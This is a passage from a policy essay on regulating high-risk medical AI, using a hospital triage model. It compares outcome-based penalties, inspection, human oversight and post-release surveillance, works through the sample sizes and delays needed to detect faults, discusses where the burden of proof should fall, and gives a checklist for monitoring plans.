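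Gillis and colleagues accept that judging results alone can be enough when the training data closely resemble real conditions and penalties are effective. They are less hopeful when a company's liability is limited, since it may not be able to pay for the harm it causes. A regulator that inspects the model instead may not understand a complex one and may have to rely on a simplified description, which has to preserve whatever the company and the regulator disagree about.

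### Human oversight, proven performance and early release

Stanovsky and colleagues would require a human to oversee every high-risk system, and audits of its real outputs rather than its benchmark scores. A nurse who corrects a dangerous ranking protects that patient immediately, but oversight also makes the fault harder to detect from outcomes. If nurses prevent half of the excess harms at the triage hospital, the harm rate rises to 2.25% instead of 2.5%, and the test needs about 20,200 decisions instead of 5,230. The alarm comes on day 237 instead of day 128, after 81 excess harms instead of 88.

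Oversight is still worth having, because it halves the harm each month. But a regulator who requires it should also require hospitals to count how often staff overrule the model, since a rise in that number can reveal a fault within days. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that a human overseer may approve everything without thinking, and call for research on interfaces that keep experts engaged.

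The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven performance should matter more than explanation when doctors use AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Convincing medical theories have often turned out to be wrong. A regulator who insisted on an explanation might therefore reject a more accurate system in favour of a less accurate one.

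This is a convincing argument about what should count as evidence. But it requires somebody to have tested the system, and Lunde's results suggest that hardly anyone has tested these devices on patient outcomes. Proof also applies only to the conditions of the test. Even a perfect trial of the triage model would not show how it performs after the units of the blood results change. Some understanding of how the model uses those results would help staff find the resulting fault, even if it wasn't needed to approve the model.

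One argument for early release is that delay harms patients. If triage without the model harms 2.2% of patients, each year without a working model means 100 more patients harmed at this hospital. Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, would add surveillance after release rather than expand the review before it. It would focus this surveillance on devices that could seriously harm patients and may give different outputs for identical inputs.

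Some of these devices would undergo their original tests again, at intervals that lengthen while the results stay good. For others, hospitals' record systems would collect data on errors, safety events and bad outcomes, and a shared registry would compare hospitals. Manufacturers and hospitals would take part voluntarily, partly to reduce their legal risks.

This scheme would probably miss the triage fault, because it targets unpredictable devices and a fixed triage model always gives the same output for the same input. Repeating the original tests wouldn't reveal the fault, because the blood results in those test cases are still in the right units. The registry is the best part of the proposal because it would let hospitals pool outcomes, and there is no good reason to confine it to unpredictable devices. Voluntary membership is a weakness, because hospitals with bad results may be the least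 willing to join, just as New York employers with bad audits may have been unwilling to publish them.

### Irreversible harm, rare harm and small groups

A bank can correct a wrongful refusal and compensate the applicant, but nobody can reverse a death, so a penalty afterwards can only deter and support the family. Only inspection, a trial of limited size or a human who checks the output can prevent the first deaths from a bad model, because these safeguards act before release or at the moment of decision. Early release with surveillance is therefore the weakest of the four approaches when errors can be fatal.

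Rare harms are a problem for all four. Suppose a system harms one person in 10,000 and a fault raises this by a quarter. Detecting the rise would take 21 years at the triage hospital's volume, so surveillance won't find it and a trial can't rule it out. A nurse who checks 5,000 rankings a year would see one extra case every eight years, which is too few to notice. The best option is to construct the dangerous situations and run the model on them before release. Gillis and colleagues call a similar approach stress testing, after the tests regulators apply to banks. Stanovsky and colleagues' doubts about benchmarks still apply, and such a test might miss a rare failure, but it is better than counting harms for decades.

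Inspection has another advantage for small groups, because an inspector can test the AI on every recorded case from the group, while a hospital has to wait for such patients to arrive. A trial usually has too few patients from any small group unless its designers recruit more. A shared registry also helps, because a group that is 5% of one hospital's patients may number thousands across twenty hospitals. Individual oversight helps least, since a nurse who sees a few patients from the group each week can't tell a pattern from bad luck.

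### The burden of proof

A regulator can let hospitals use a model until someone shows that it is faulty, or restrict it until someone shows that it is acceptable. Both policies require almost the same amount of evidence, since the hospital needs 5,230 decisions to detect the 1.25 fault and about 5,610 to rule it out.

The burden of proof does change how many patients the model ranks in the meantime and which mistake is more likely. In the table, the restricted hospital uses the model for 41 days, until it has ranked 5,610 patients, then returns to ordinary triage for the 90 days until the last outcomes arrive. It can't ban the model from the start, because it needs outcomes from patients the model has ranked.

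| | Free use until proven faulty | Restricted until proven acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions needed | 5,230 | 5,610 |
| Day of the result | 128 | 131 |
| Patients ranked by then | 17,600 | 5,610 |
| Excess harms by then, if the model is faulty | 88 | 28 |
| Chance that a faulty model passes | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that a working model fails | 5% | 20% |

If the model works, restricting it increases harm, because ordinary triage harms about 25 more patients during the 90-day wait than the model would. The restriction reduces expected harm if the model is more than 40% likely to have the fault that multiplies the harm rate by 1.25, which is the same threshold as for switching the model off during a review. If the suspected fault doubles the harm rate, restricting the model during the wait prevents 222 harms, and a 10% chance of the fault is enough for the restriction to reduce expected harm.

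The same 40% threshold applies when weighing the two kinds of mistake. Passing a faulty model harms 150 more patients a year than ordinary triage would, while failing a working model means 100 patients a year are harmed who would have been spared. Restriction makes passing a faulty model 15 percentage points less likely and failing a working one 15 points more likely. Some people think that a harm caused by a new machine is worse than one the machine could have prevented. If a regulator counts harms caused by the model double, the threshold falls to 25%.

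Restriction also has the practical advantage of giving developers a reason to collect data. With only a week's results, a model with the 1.25 fault passes 69% of the time under free use, so a developer who wants to hide a fault benefits from a small test. Under restriction, even a working model passes only about one time in five, so its developer will want a larger test and will want hospitals to record outcomes promptly.

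For rare harms, the same rule would amount to a permanent restriction. If the baseline is one harm in 10,000 decisions, showing that the rate is less than 1.25 times the baseline takes about 1.15 million decisions, or 23 years at this hospital. A regulator that imposes such a rule should admit that it is refusing the model. If it doesn't want to refuse the model, it has to accept a looser limit or rely on other evidence.

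Small groups need a looser limit too. Collecting 5,610 cases from the group that makes up 5% of patients would take more than two years of full use. Ruling out a doubling takes only about 480 cases, or 71 days, but gives the group weaker protection than everyone else.

If the regulator demands this proof for 20 such groups, the main danger shifts from a false alarm to a working model failing at least one test. A working model with an 80% chance of passing each test has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20, if the tests are independent. To give it an 80% chance overall, the hospital needs about 1,030 cases from each group, which takes five months of full use. That is a long time to use a model under restriction, but the information would be valuable for groups whose results are hidden in the overall rate.

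### A checklist for a monitoring plan

A regulator should be able to find six things in a monitoring plan. The Commission could ask for all of them in its template, and a hospital can ask its supplier for them now.

| What the plan should state | Answer at the triage hospital | Reason to send the plan back |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest detectable harm | A rise from 2% to 2.5%, with the source of the 2% | It promises to detect "significant deterioration" without a size |
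| Power | 80% after 5,230 decisions, with a 5% false-alarm rate | It gives an alarm threshold but no sample size |
| Expected excess harms | 88 by the alarm, at full use | It counts only the 26 whose outcomes are known by then |
| Outcome lag | 90 days, so the alarm comes on day 128 | It promises an alarm before enough outcomes can arrive |
| Groups covered | The 5% group on its own, with a doubling detected by day 147 | It reports only the overall rate |
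| Stopping rule | An automatic pause at 122 harms, unless a named clinician gives written reasons against it | A committee will "consider" the results |

The answers also have to be consistent with each other, which a regulator can check with the sample-size formula. Suppose a clinic has 5,000 patients a year and a baseline harm rate of 1%. It promises 80% power to detect a rise of a quarter, to 1.25%, from six months of patients. But those 2,500 patients give only 36% power, and 80% would take about 10,600 patients, or more than two years. The clinic could truthfully promise 80% power to detect a doubling from two months of patients, though it would also have to wait for their outcomes. To detect a smaller rise in reasonable time, it would have to pool its results with other clinics or find a measure that changes sooner than patient harm does.
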